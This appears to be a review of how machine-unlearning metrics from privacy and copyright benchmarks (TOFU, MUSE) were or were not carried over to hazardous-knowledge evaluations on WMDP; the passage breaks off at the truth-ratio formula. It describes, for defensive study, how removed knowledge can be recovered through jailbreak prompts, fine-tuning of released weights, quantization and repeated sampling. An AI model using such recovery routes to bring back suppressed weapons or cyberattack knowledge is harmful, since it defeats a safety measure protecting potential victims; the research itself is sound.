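# Which Privacy and Copyright Unlearning Metrics Hazardous-Knowledge Evaluators Adopted, and Which They Left Behind

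## What does an unlearning metric measure, and for whom?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer holds certain data or knowledge. Most current work concerns large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on enormous collections of it. A developer may want to remove a private person's details, a copyrighted novel, or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. Researchers developed many of their measures of success while working on privacy and copyright, and those who later turned to weapons and cyberattacks kept only some of them.

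Deleting information from a model is harder than deleting it from a database because training turns text into billions of numbers, the model's weights, and no single weight holds a person's address or a paragraph of a novel. The surest remedy is to train a new model without the data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, note that researchers often call this the "gold standard", but that its cost is often prohibitive for today's models. Many thousands of people might also request deletion under the European Union's "right to be forgotten", though whether that right covers trained models is disputed. Unlearning methods are a cheaper substitute that alters the existing model, and an unlearning metric checks whether the alteration worked.

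*TOFU* (2024), by Maini, Feng and colleagues, uses profiles of 200 fictional authors that the language model GPT-4 invented, including a novelist named Carmen Montenegro. Suppose a developer trains a model on all 200 profiles and Montenegro then asks to be removed. The questions and answers about her are the forget set, the data whose effect on the model should be removed. The other 199 profiles are the retain set, whose effect should stay the same. A model trained in the same way on only those 199 profiles is the retrained reference model. If unlearning worked perfectly, the developer's model would then be indistinguishable from the reference model.

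The reference model may still answer some questions about Montenegro correctly. Historical fiction is a common genre, so a model that never saw her name in training could guess that she writes it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a retrained model will answer part of the forget set correctly because it generalizes from other data, and that a properly unlearned model should also answer that part correctly. Deletion removes only the extra knowledge gained from training on the forget set.

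### Deleting records and removing a capability

Someone who requests deletion wants the influence of specific records removed from a model, while a safety evaluator wants to stop users from obtaining knowledge of a hazardous subject, whichever documents the model learned it from. A lucky guess about a novelist's genre is harmless, but a correct guess about a weapon is what the evaluator fears, even if the model worked it out from innocent textbooks. Bogen and colleagues point out that high school chemistry contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. Removing the whole curriculum would address that danger but also remove a lot of harmless knowledge.

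Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference between removing the influence of examples and removing an ability with a training set of simple shapes and a forget set of one star and two circles. If the influence of those three items is removed, the model still recognizes circles, because its training data contains many others, but it can no longer recognize stars, because the data contained few others. To remove the ability to recognize both shapes, a method has to go beyond the examples it is given. They call removing the influence of the examples "untraining" and would reserve "unlearning" for removing the ability. They classify deleting a user's data as untraining and removing dangerous behavior as unlearning.

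Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose the opposite terminology. They reserve "machine unlearning" for the deletion of a precisely specified forget set and want other names for the rest, because a safety target depends on a policy somebody has to choose. For example, stopping a model from helping with bombs could mean removing only step-by-step instructions or also the broader chemistry that bears on them, and no list of training documents can settle which. The two papers disagree about vocabulary and about whether an imagined retraining run still defines success in the safety case, but they divide the cases in nearly the same way.

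Copyright fits the division less neatly. A song's owner can show the words at issue but usually cannot say which training documents contained them. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched one training corpus for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" and found matching stretches in at least 147 documents. Elsewhere they found the lyrics in a Python file and a restaurant review. They then assembled forget sets by keyword search and ran an unlearning method on them. Averaged over six models, the number of passages a model could reproduce fell by 21.4% for the works they wanted to suppress and by 23.4% for works they wanted left alone. Privacy requests are also unclear in scope. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's pictures covers family photographs, or photographs with that person in the background.

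The assumption that a requester hands over a list of records fits the benchmarks better than it fits real requests. Even so, a songwriter has a fixed text that anyone can compare with the model's output, but a safety evaluator has neither a list of documents nor a fixed text, since a dangerous answer is dangerous in any wording. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) rates privacy and legal compliance as the most viable use of unlearning because it deals with identifiable pieces of data.

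### Three benchmarks

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared software library for unlearning research, describes TOFU, WMDP and MUSE as the field's three most cited and used benchmarks.

TOFU appeared in January 2024. Maini and colleagues gave each of the 200 invented authors 20 questions and answers, then fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on the whole set (fine-tuning is a further, shorter round of training). The task is to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. They had in mind a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. Because the authors are fictitious, their details cannot have been in the models' earlier training, so building a reference model takes only a round of fine-tuning without the forget set. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via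 Orthogonal Projections* (2026) still uses TOFU for this reason. Maini and colleagues left out the removal of bad behaviors, which they considered a matter for the separate field of alignment.

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, followed in March 2024. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, present 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions. *TULIP* (2026), a method paper that tests on both TOFU and WMDP, counts 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Publishing dangerous questions would have helped attackers, so the experts who wrote the benchmark asked about knowledge that leads up to the hazardous material, is closely related to it or forms a component of it. Li and colleagues tested unlearning on the released versions of Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, without first training them on the knowledge to be removed. They did not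 identify the documents that knowledge came from, so their forget set uses biology papers from PubMed and passages from GitHub to represent the subjects. They did not attempt unlearning for chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to the model's general abilities. Unlearning here is meant to protect potential victims of an attack, who have made no request and may have no data in the model.

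Li and colleagues contrast their approach with unlearning for copyright or privacy. They do not let the unlearning method train on the test questions, because they want methods that can remove a whole body of hazardous knowledge from limited samples.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, July 2024) tests the removal of BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels from models with seven billion weights. For the novels, the retain set consists of articles from a fan encyclopedia, because the model should lose the books but keep general knowledge about them. The benchmark covers what two parties want. The data owner wants the model to stop reciting the text, to stop answering questions about it, and to give no sign that the text was ever in the training data. The company running the model wants it to remain useful after large removals and after successive requests. Lee and colleagues explain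 the need to leave no sign with the example of a patient whose records helped train a diagnostic model. Anyone who can establish that the records were in the training set can connect that patient with the disease.

WMDP was published four months before MUSE, so it could not have considered and rejected MUSE's metrics. Some ingredients of those metrics were older, though, and WMDP does cite TOFU. It lists TOFU among benchmarks with artificially chosen deletion sets and contrasts them with its own use of real-world information. This is an objection to TOFU's data, not to its scoring methods.

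TOFU and MUSE together provide four kinds of metric that hazardous-knowledge evaluators could have adopted. Safety evaluations mostly rely on the kinds in the last two rows below.

| Kind of metric | What it measures | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Text-overlap score | How closely the model's output matches the deleted text, or the answer to a question about it | An author whose words the model might reproduce |
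| Truth ratio | How likely the model makes wrong answers compared with the right one | A person whom the deleted data describe |
| Privacy-leakage score | Whether an outsider could tell that the data were once in the training set | A person for whom inclusion is itself revealing |
| Comparison with a retrained reference model | Whether the model behaves like one that never saw the forget set | Anyone with a claim to deletion |
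| Near-chance accuracy | Whether the model does little better than guessing on questions about a hazardous subject | Possible victims of an ordinary user |
| Recovery test | Whether someone can bring the removed knowledge back | Possible victims of a determined user |

### Who the adversary is, and what access they have

The adversary in a privacy case may already possess the data. Barez and colleagues describe two relevant attacks. In membership inference, the attacker has a record and tries to tell whether it was in the training set, mostly from the probability the model assigns to the text. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct the training data from the model. The patient in the MUSE example faces membership inference, which requires access to the model's probabilities as well as its answers. The private individual in TOFU faces a much simpler threat, from anyone who types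 that individual's name into a chatbot. The threat to a copyright holder is a user who can supply the opening of a passage and receive the rest.

The safety adversary wants the content and does not care where the model got it. What they can do depends on which of roughly three levels of access they have.

At the lowest level, called black-box access, the adversary can only send queries. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) assumes about the weakest adversary possible, someone who asks plain questions in various formats without specially optimized prompts. Unlearning methods struggled even against this adversary. Li and colleagues allow slightly more access in WMDP's main test, where the adversary sees the model's words and the numerical scores behind them, but not its internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer.

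The middle level is fine-tuning through a service. The customer supplies training examples and the provider does the training, so the weights never leave the provider's computers. Li and colleagues exclude fine-tuning after unlearning from their threat model, arguing that a provider can always apply unlearning just before deploying the model. The argument is sound, but the provider would have to repeat the unlearning for each customer's fine-tuned model.

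An adversary who has the model's weights does not need to go through a provider. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) describes someone who downloads the unlearned model and trains it further, holding a small part of the forget set but no copy of the model from before unlearning. In the WMDP paper, Li and colleagues say that their work does not address such relearning in open models. They claim only that unlearning before release would stop people from misusing an open model without modifying it. Yet anyone can download all three models they tested. A good result under WMDP's original assumptions is therefore mainly evidence about a service built on the model, and much weaker evidence about the weights.

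Other publications set stricter standards. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that unlearning should ideally withstand deliberate extraction attempts, unfamiliar situations such as foreign languages, and small amounts of fine-tuning. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls for tests against adversaries who know which unlearning procedure the developer used and adapt to it, because any competent attacker would soon exhaust a fixed list of prompts.

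Recovery is a worry in privacy and copyright too. Another survey, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), gives much the same characteristic failure for all three purposes, in which someone can recover personal data, protected expression or a suppressed dangerous skill. But it ranks robustness first among the things to check for safety, and third for privacy, after whether the removal took effect and whether it was complete. Its list for copyright doesn't include robustness.

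## Which metrics do hazardous-knowledge evaluations report?

Nine evaluations of hazardous-knowledge removal that appeared between March 2024 and September 2026 all report accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Five also test whether the removed knowledge can be recovered. One measures an adapted form of text overlap between the model's written answers and correct ones. None uses truth ratios, membership inference or a retrained reference model for hazardous knowledge, and none argues that these metrics would be wrong for it.

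The nine papers are a hand-picked sample of those that test on WMDP, chosen without a systematic search, so other papers may well report membership inference or text overlap on hazardous knowledge. The sample also leaves out the private tests that AI companies and governments run.

Four of the papers are mainly about safety. Li and colleagues introduced WMDP. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge or merely hides it. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether the knowledge comes back in ordinary conversation. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to slow down an attacker who retrains a released model for harmful ends.

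A fifth paper, by Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compares twelve existing unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions. The remaining four propose something new and try it on several benchmarks:

- Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, concentrate unlearning on the most informative words of the forget set.
- Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, leave the weights alone and alter the model's activations when a query resembles the forget set.
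- Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, combine unlearning with a mechanism that detects questions about the removed material and refuses them.
- Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, merge several unlearned models to save on repeated tuning.

### Who reports what

The table below covers only each paper's work on hazardous knowledge. "Adopted" means that the researchers report the metric in its usual form, and "adapted" means that they report a changed version. "Argued against" means that they give a reason not to rely on it. "Not used" means only that they do not report it, and does not imply why.

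| Paper | Text overlap | Truth ratio | Membership inference | Retrained reference | Near-chance accuracy | Recovery test | Reason stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used | Adopted | Adopted | Multiple choice is automatic and easy for others to reuse |
| Łucki and colleagues | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used | Adopted | Adopted | One successful recovery shows that unlearning failed |
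| Fan and colleagues | Adapted | Not used | Not used | Not used | Adopted, but argued against as the only measure | Adopted | Multiple choice hides what the model writes |
| Rosati and colleagues | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used | Adopted | Adopted | Attackers can retrain released weights |
| Pan and Wang | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used | Adopted | Adopted | Single questions can overstate forgetting |
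| Koh and colleagues | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used | Adopted | Not used | WMDP is multiple-choice |
| Turani and colleagues | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used | Adopted | Not used | None |
| *Distinguishable Deletion* | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used | Adopted | Not used | None |
| *UnlearningSoup* | Not used | Not used | Not used | Not used | Adopted | Not used | None |

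Most of the papers report accuracy on WMDP alongside accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in 57 subjects. The aim is to bring the WMDP score near 25% while hardly changing the MMLU score. Łucki and colleagues count whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, even if the model would refuse to reply, because otherwise a model that had only learned to refuse would appear to have forgotten.

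Unlearning does not always reduce WMDP accuracy to chance, which is 25%. *Distinguishable Deletion* brings a seven-billion-parameter model from 64.6% to 25.7% on the biology questions. In the experiments of Koh and colleagues, who use a smaller model that starts at 53.0%, no method gets below 36.5%. They compared WMDP scores using a version of each method with an MMLU score of about 35%, so that all the methods would have lost a similar amount of general knowledge. They use WMDP accuracy to rank the methods, not to show that any of them succeeded.

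The recovery tests differ widely in what they let the adversary do. Pan and Wang allow only ordinary conversation with the model. Li and colleagues use adversarial prompts and also examine the model's internal activations. Łucki and colleagues and Rosati and colleagues assume an adversary who has the model's weights, and Fan and colleagues cover both prompting and further training. Nearly all of these tests still measure recovery by WMDP accuracy, so they extend the multiple-choice score rather than replace it.

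Fan and colleagues also list the benchmarks and kinds of question that the developers of twelve unlearning methods had used. Developers tested seven of these methods on WMDP, including RMU, which Li and colleagues published with the benchmark. For all seven, they measured forgetting on WMDP only by multiple choice, not by the model's written answers. For six of the seven, they also ran some test of robustness on WMDP.

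Three of those seven evaluations looked at written answers in connection with WMDP, but only to check that the model was still useful. The WMDP paper, for instance, uses MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation. So the developers had ways of judging free text but did not apply them to the knowledge they wanted to remove.

### The reasons that researchers give

Six of the nine papers give a reason for at least part of their choice of metrics. Most of these reasons explain why a paper includes a metric. Only the reason from Koh and colleagues comes close to explaining why the privacy and copyright metrics are missing.

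Li and colleagues wanted an automatic measure that other researchers could easily use, and they note that multiple choice is a common way to test a language model's knowledge. They were comparing it with the private, manual and highly specific testing that AI developers did at the time. Their questions, which cost more than $200,000 to develop, made a public comparison possible. This is a good reason to prefer multiple choice to secret expert testing, but it doesn't show whether truth ratios or text overlap would also have been useful.

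Koh and colleagues say they report accuracy because WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions, and later add that this format does not capture fine-grained performance. The format makes text overlap awkward to measure, since a model that picks a letter produces no passage to compare. It interferes much less with a truth ratio, because every WMDP question supplies the right and wrong answers, and an evaluator could calculate something similar from the wording of the options. Membership inference and the retrained reference model face a more serious obstacle, because both require a list of the documents from which the model learned the hazardous material, and WMDP provides no such list.

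Turani and colleagues say that WMDP targets a capability rather than a fact about a particular entity. They use this distinction only to describe the benchmark, though it could start an argument for different metrics.

Only Fan and colleagues argue at length about metrics. They object that multiple-choice accuracy shows which option a model prefers but not what it would write for a user. They add an entailment score, which measures whether the unlearned model's written answer is factually consistent with the original model's. A high score means that the unlearned model can still supply the information. Like a text-overlap score, the entailment score compares two answers, but it compares their meaning instead of their wording, which suits hazardous knowledge better.

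The reference answer is a weak point of the method. Fan and colleagues treat the original model's response as correct, but that model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered only 67% of WMDP's biology questions correctly when Pan and Wang tested it before unlearning. The method counts unlearning as successful when the unlearned model differs from the original, but it doesn't check whether the result resembles a model that never had the knowledge, as a comparison with a retrained model would.

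Adding a score for written answers changes which methods look good. Some unlearning methods train a model to answer "I don't know" to questions about the forget set. These methods look much weaker than others on multiple-choice tests, which Fan and colleagues consider one of the main reasons few researchers use them. Their results on written answers vary far more, and some methods do considerably better than their multiple-choice accuracy suggests. If evaluators had scored written answers from the start, they might have pursued different methods.

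The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* gives a reason for treating copyright differently from hazardous knowledge. Stopping a model from reproducing a protected text is usually enough to address the copyright threat, so copyright evaluations tend to rely on exact matches or ROUGE, a family of scores for how much wording two texts share. For hazardous knowledge, the survey sets a higher minimum of "true forgetting", which strictly means that the model is equivalent to one retrained without the forget set.

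By this reasoning, text overlap is too weak a test for hazardous knowledge, and a retrained reference model should matter more here than it does for copyright. The nine papers mostly omit text overlap, as the reasoning suggests, but they also omit the reference model. Łucki and colleagues call being indistinguishable from a retrained model the gold standard of unlearning, yet they measure hazardous knowledge by WMDP accuracy.

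### The same method on different benchmarks

Papers that test one method on several benchmarks offer a more direct comparison, because the researchers, the method and usually the code stay the same while the metrics change. In the next table, forget quality is TOFU's statistical test of whether the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the retrained reference model follow the same distribution, and PrivLeak is MUSE's privacy-leakage score.

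| Paper | On TOFU | On MUSE | On WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Forget quality, PrivLeak, retrained reference model | No test | Accuracy and MMLU |
| Turani and colleagues | Forget quality, membership inference, retrained reference model, recovery tests | Text overlap, PrivLeak, retrained reference model | Accuracy (cybersecurity only) and MMLU |
| *Distinguishable Deletion* | Text overlap, truth ratio, language quality, recovery tests | Text overlap, recovery tests | Accuracy and MMLU |
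| *UnlearningSoup* | Text overlap, truth ratio, language quality, recovery tests | Text overlap, recovery tests | Accuracy and MMLU |

*Distinguishable Deletion* combines four measures in its TOFU score for forgetting: ROUGE, the truth ratio, the probability of a paraphrased answer, and extraction strength, which reflects how easily a model completes a memorized text from its opening. A second language model also judges whether the answers are fluent, relevant and correct. For MUSE, the paper reports how closely the model reproduces the original text and how well it answers questions about that text. For WMDP, it reports only the percentage of questions answered correctly and the MMLU score.

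The paper's main claim is that its method gives coherent refusals where others produce gibberish. On TOFU, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the judge scores language quality at 8.7 for the new method and 0.3 for RMU. On WMDP's biology questions, the two methods' accuracies are 25.7% and 25.6%. WMDP accuracy does not measure coherence, so it cannot show whether the new method has this advantage. The TOFU scores do not show how RMU would write about biology, because the paper used different models for the two benchmarks.

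*UnlearningSoup* makes the same division, but all five of its authors also worked on *Distinguishable Deletion*, so the two papers are better treated as one example than as two. In its review of evaluation methods, *UnlearningSoup* describes ROUGE-L, probability and accuracy as often insufficient for a full assessment of unlearning, and presents the truth ratio and extraction strength as responses to that problem. Yet its own score for forgetting on WMDP is an average of two accuracies, one for biology and one for cybersecurity.

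Neither paper includes PrivLeak, the privacy score, among its metrics for MUSE, although it was part of MUSE from the beginning. MUSE tests unlearning on news articles and novels, so the omission weakens the idea that researchers drop the score because the knowledge is hazardous.

Koh and colleagues report PrivLeak on TOFU, Turani and colleagues report it on MUSE, and both compare their models with a retrained one. Neither group reports these metrics for WMDP. Turani and colleagues also ran recovery tests on TOFU, trying seven kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a safeguard) on questions about fictional authors, but they report no such tests for WMDP. There they report only accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, which fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, and an almost unchanged MMLU score.

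The lack of recovery tests is more surprising than the lack of membership inference. Membership inference came from privacy research, and a safety evaluator might reasonably have no use for it, but safety researchers themselves ask for recovery tests. All four papers omit recovery tests for hazardous knowledge, yet three of them run such tests on harmless material. Researchers would be unlikely to do this if they were choosing metrics to suit hazardous knowledge. It is what one would expect if they report each benchmark's usual scores and run additional tests on the benchmark they use most, which is TOFU in all four papers.

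The habit of reusing metrics can be reasonable, because it lets papers compare their results. Turani and colleagues can compare their WMDP result with the published result for RMU only if they report the same metric. A team that introduced a new score for WMDP would have to rerun every earlier method to make the same comparison. The need to compare results probably explains much of the habit, though none of the four papers gives it as a reason for its choice of metrics.

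Researchers can also change how they measure forgetting. Fan and colleagues' list of earlier methods includes three that were tested on both WMDP and MUSE, all with multiple choice on WMDP and written answers on MUSE. Fan was the lead author of the papers behind two of the three, before arguing with colleagues against relying on multiple choice for WMDP.

### What shared software made available

Missing code might seem a simpler explanation. Until 2025 each benchmark had its own code, and a metric written for one would not necessarily run on another. Dorna and colleagues built OpenUnlearning partly to solve this problem. They complained, for example, that TOFU's code lacked the membership-inference tests from MUSE.

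The first public version of Dorna and colleagues' library, released in March 2025, covered only TOFU and MUSE. They added WMDP later. The library includes 16 unlearning metrics and three kinds of stress test: relearning, reading the model's internal activations, and quantization, which stores the weights with less numerical precision and can bring suppressed knowledge back. Dorna and colleagues say a main benefit is that users can apply one benchmark's metrics to another, and they give the example of PrivLeak, which they carried from MUSE into TOFU. This was fairly easy because both benchmarks can supply a retrained reference model.

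For WMDP, they connected the library to the LM Evaluation Harness, a general program that runs standard tests on a language model and counts the correct answers. They also suggest using the Harness's tests on TOFU and MUSE. The transfers they describe apply either a privacy metric to another privacy benchmark or a general test used for WMDP to the privacy and copyright benchmarks. Neither applies a privacy or copyright metric to WMDP. Their overview of the library sorts metrics into memorization, privacy and utility, and lists WMDP accuracy under utility with MMLU.

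Some metrics would have needed more than code to transfer to WMDP. PrivLeak, for example, depends on a retrained reference model, which WMDP does not have. Text overlap would have been easier to transfer. Dorna and colleagues point out that WMDP and MUSE both contain long documents like those used in a model's initial training. An evaluator could therefore give a model the opening of one of WMDP's biology papers and compare its continuation with the original, as MUSE does with news articles, though this might not measure hazardous knowledge well.

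All four papers that test one method on several benchmarks used OpenUnlearning. Koh and colleagues built their experiments on its code, Turani and colleagues followed its protocol for TOFU, and *Distinguishable Deletion* and *UnlearningSoup* took their versions of earlier methods and their basic TOFU metrics from it. Each team had code for measuring text overlap, truth ratios and relearning, and each reported accuracy and MMLU for WMDP.

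## How did text-overlap scores and truth ratios fare?

Hazardous-knowledge evaluators adopted neither text-overlap scores nor truth ratios. The researchers who scored written answers to WMDP's questions judged the meaning of the answers instead of text overlap, with good reason. WMDP's accuracy score already does something similar to a truth ratio, since it compares the probability a model assigns to the right answer with the probabilities it assigns to the wrong ones.

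### How ROUGE-L works

ROUGE-L, the usual text-overlap score in unlearning research, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between. If the reference text is "The bakery on Mill Street opens at seven" and a model writes "The bakery opens at seven every day", the longest shared sequence is the five words "the bakery opens at seven".

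Three scores use that count. Recall divides it by the length of the reference, which gives 5/8, or 0.63. Precision divides it by the length of the model's answer, which gives 5/7, or 0.71. The F1 score combines the two by dividing twice the count by the total length of both texts, which gives 10/15, or 0.67. Word order affects all three scores. "At seven the bakery opens" contains five words from the reference, but only three are in the same order, so its recall is 3/8, or 0.38.

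TOFU uses recall as a stand-in for accuracy that tolerates slightly different phrasing. MUSE uses F1 when testing whether a model can continue a passage. The choice affects long answers most. If the reference is a single email address and a 50-word reply includes it, recall is 1 but F1 is 0.04.

### Passages, questions and extraction strength

MUSE uses ROUGE-L in two of its tests of forgetting. VerbMem, short for verbatim memorization, gives the model the opening of a passage from the forget set and compares the model's continuation with the real one. KnowMem, short for knowledge memorization, uses questions that GPT-4 wrote from the same texts and compares the model's answers with reference answers. For a BBC article about a new appointment for the Member of Parliament Stuart McDonald, the question is what the position is, and the reference answer is "The SNP's new treasurer". A model that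 could no longer reproduce the article's wording but could still answer questions about its content would score low on VerbMem and high on KnowMem. Each test reports the average over the whole forget set.

Extraction strength, a stricter measure, is based on how much of a text a model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. A model that needs the first two words of a ten-word answer scores 0.8, and one that needs the first eight scores 0.2. *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) recommends it over ROUGE-L because it held up better in recovery tests.

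Wang and colleagues, who work on removing memorized data, also explain why they left WMDP's multiple-choice accuracy, the main metric safety evaluators use, out of their comparison. They wanted measures that apply to any task, and multiple-choice accuracy depends on questions written by hand.

A low ROUGE-L score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Before Maini and colleagues trained two models on TOFU's fictional authors, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 and Phi-1.5 scored 0.44, although neither could have known anything about these people. After training, the scores rose to 0.98 and 0.87. Much of the initial overlap probably came from repeating the author's name and the phrasing of the question, because TOFU's reference answers are full sentences. A model that knows nothing about the authors therefore scores around 0.4 on TOFU, but the floor would be different on a benchmark with shorter answers.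 On a four-option test, the floor is 25% whatever the subject, because that is the expected score from guessing.

### What shared wording misses

Two more answers about the bakery show how ROUGE-L can go wrong. "The bakery on Mill Street opens at nine" has a recall of 0.88 but gives the wrong time. "You can buy bread there from 7 a.m." is correct but has a recall of zero.

Researchers have found both kinds of error on harmless material. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives examples from TOFU in which false answers score high because they follow the reference's sentence structure, and true ones score low because they don't. In an example from *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), unimportant shared words alone raise recall to 0.5. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), one team's account of an unlearning competition, warns that a long reply could reveal an email address and still escape detection.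 *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) points to ROUGE's equal weighting of every word as a common cause. In the bakery sentence, only "seven" tells the reader when the shop opens, but it accounts for just one-eighth of the recall.

Maini and colleagues had raised a similar objection in the TOFU paper, writing that ROUGE is an incomplete measure because a question can have many correct answers. They kept it as one of several measures because it detects when a model's writing has deteriorated, which probabilities alone may not show.

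These criticisms concern fictional authors, public figures and personal data, so applying them to weapons and cyberattacks is a small inference. A model could give a dangerous answer in different words from the reference text and get a low overlap score. A harmless answer could also score high, because harmless and harmful technical passages share many standard terms.

*SHRED* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, offers some evidence of such false alarms on WMDP itself. It searched WMDP's unlearning texts for words of at least seven characters from each correct answer, and found at least one for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. On closer inspection, many of the matches were "incidental lexical collisions", in which the answer and the text shared a word but no knowledge. The search compared answers with documents, not with a model's output,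 but a ROUGE-L score would also count accidental matches like these.

The cybersecurity figure also counts against running a test like VerbMem on WMDP's documents. More than half of the correct answers share no long word with those texts. A model could become unable to recite any of the documents and still answer many of the questions from what it learned elsewhere.

### The case for keeping text overlap

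Overlap scores often agree with more sophisticated measures. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compared ROUGE-L with the ratings of an LLM judge, a second language model that estimates how much each response reveals. Across 1,280 responses from models treated with four unlearning methods, the correlation was 0.924, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In some cases, however, ROUGE-L was low even though the judge's rating indicated substantial leakage.

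*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found even closer agreement, with correlations above 0.99 among a simple keyword search, a measure of similarity in meaning, and an LLM judge. But the judge had instructions to award a point only if the response fully recovered the target keyword. That is almost the same test as the keyword search, so the two were almost certain to agree.

A correlation of 0.924 is a good reason to use ROUGE-L to rank unlearning methods, since it takes little compute and anyone can reproduce the result. It is weaker evidence that ROUGE-L can certify that a model no longer gives dangerous answers, because the two measures disagree in some of the cases a safety evaluator most needs to catch, where the model conveys the information in other words.

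Missing paraphrases is much less of a problem for copyright metrics. Copyright protects an author's expression and generally not the underlying facts, so a model that summarizes a novel without copying its wording is usually a smaller concern than one that recites a chapter. VerbMem measures recitation directly. KnowMem is harder to defend on these grounds because it compares wording to test whether a model retains knowledge.

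### How researchers scored written answers on WMDP

Three groups went beyond multiple choice and scored models' written responses to WMDP's questions. None of them used ROUGE-L for this, though all three used it on other material.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) provide the clearest comparison, because *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* studies both hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text. For WMDP, they picked 70 questions, removed the answer options and had an LLM judge rate the model's free responses from 1 to 10. For copyright, they took 15 passages of 80 words from a Harry Potter novel, gave the model the first half of each and scored its continuation with ROUGE-L. They write that these tasks "naturally have different evaluation procedures" but do not argue for this. Still, they matched the metric to the harm, while papers that simply report each benchmark's usual scores do not clearly do so.

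In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) question most benchmarks' practice of scoring only one answer, which the model produces by choosing the most likely next word at every step. Chatbots usually choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. The paper's metric, leak@k, is the expected score of the most revealing answer out of k attempts, each of which can be scored with ROUGE-L, a judge or another measure.

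Repeated attempts can expose a fact that a model rarely reveals. If the fact appears in 2% of the model's answers, someone who asks 64 times has a 73% chance of seeing it at least once. In one of Reisizadeh and colleagues' examples, a MUSE question asks for the new number of a Polish bus route. Three models that had unlearned the article by different methods gave irrelevant answers at first, but each gave the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 attempts. So did the retrained reference model, which had never seen the article and presumably guessed. Scoring a model by the worst of many answers can therefore count a lucky guess as a leak. The retrained model's result gives a privacy evaluator reason to discount the other models' correct answers. A safety evaluator has less reason to discount them, though a user who doesn't know which of the 64 answers is correct gains little.

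Reisizadeh and colleagues used accuracy and an LLM judge on WMDP. For TOFU, the judge decides only whether the model has forgotten the information, but it grades WMDP answers from 1 to 3 because the researchers consider that benchmark more complex and want to record different levels of leakage. Partial leakage matters more on WMDP, since a partial answer about a hazardous process may still help someone, while one about a novelist's parents is of little consequence.

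Fan and colleagues use an entailment score. In the latest version of their paper, it compares each answer with the ground truth instead of the original model's response, which may be wrong. The original model scores 0.70. They compare RMU, which disrupts a model's internal activations on hazardous text, with NPO, which trains the model to move away from its original predictions on that text. The resulting models have almost the same multiple-choice accuracy, 27% for RMU and 28% for NPO, but their entailment scores are 0.16 and 0.02. For the Harry Potter novels, they keep KnowMem.

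NPO's lower score is not necessarily the better result. In Fan and colleagues' example, the NPO model answers a question with a meaningless string of characters. An entailment score counts this as successful unlearning because gibberish does not imply the right answer. ROUGE-L and an LLM judge that checks only for leaked information would do the same. Measuring meaning handles paraphrase, but it does not distinguish a model that has lost one subject from a model that can no longer write. To distinguish them, evaluators also need to test the model on other tasks, as Fan and colleagues do.

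LLM judges also make errors. Qiu and colleagues describe them as adaptable but opaque and open to bias. *Unlearning That Lasts* reduces some of the ambiguity with explicit rules. One requires the judge to count a response as a leak if it contains the full fact, even if the response also contradicts it. This rule would suit hazardous knowledge, since a user may be able to work out which statement is true.

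The abbreviation "ES" means entailment score in Fan and colleagues' paper but extraction strength in Wang and colleagues'. For forgetting, the goal is a low value on both, but entailment score measures meaning, while extraction strength measures exact wording.

### What the truth ratio measures

A truth ratio doesn't depend on what the model writes. It uses the probabilities that the model assigns to answers that somebody else has written. Maini and colleagues start with a question from TOFU, such as which genre Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. GPT-4 paraphrases the right answer ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and writes five wrong answers in the same form, for example with "Romance" in place of "Historical Fiction". The truth ratio is then:

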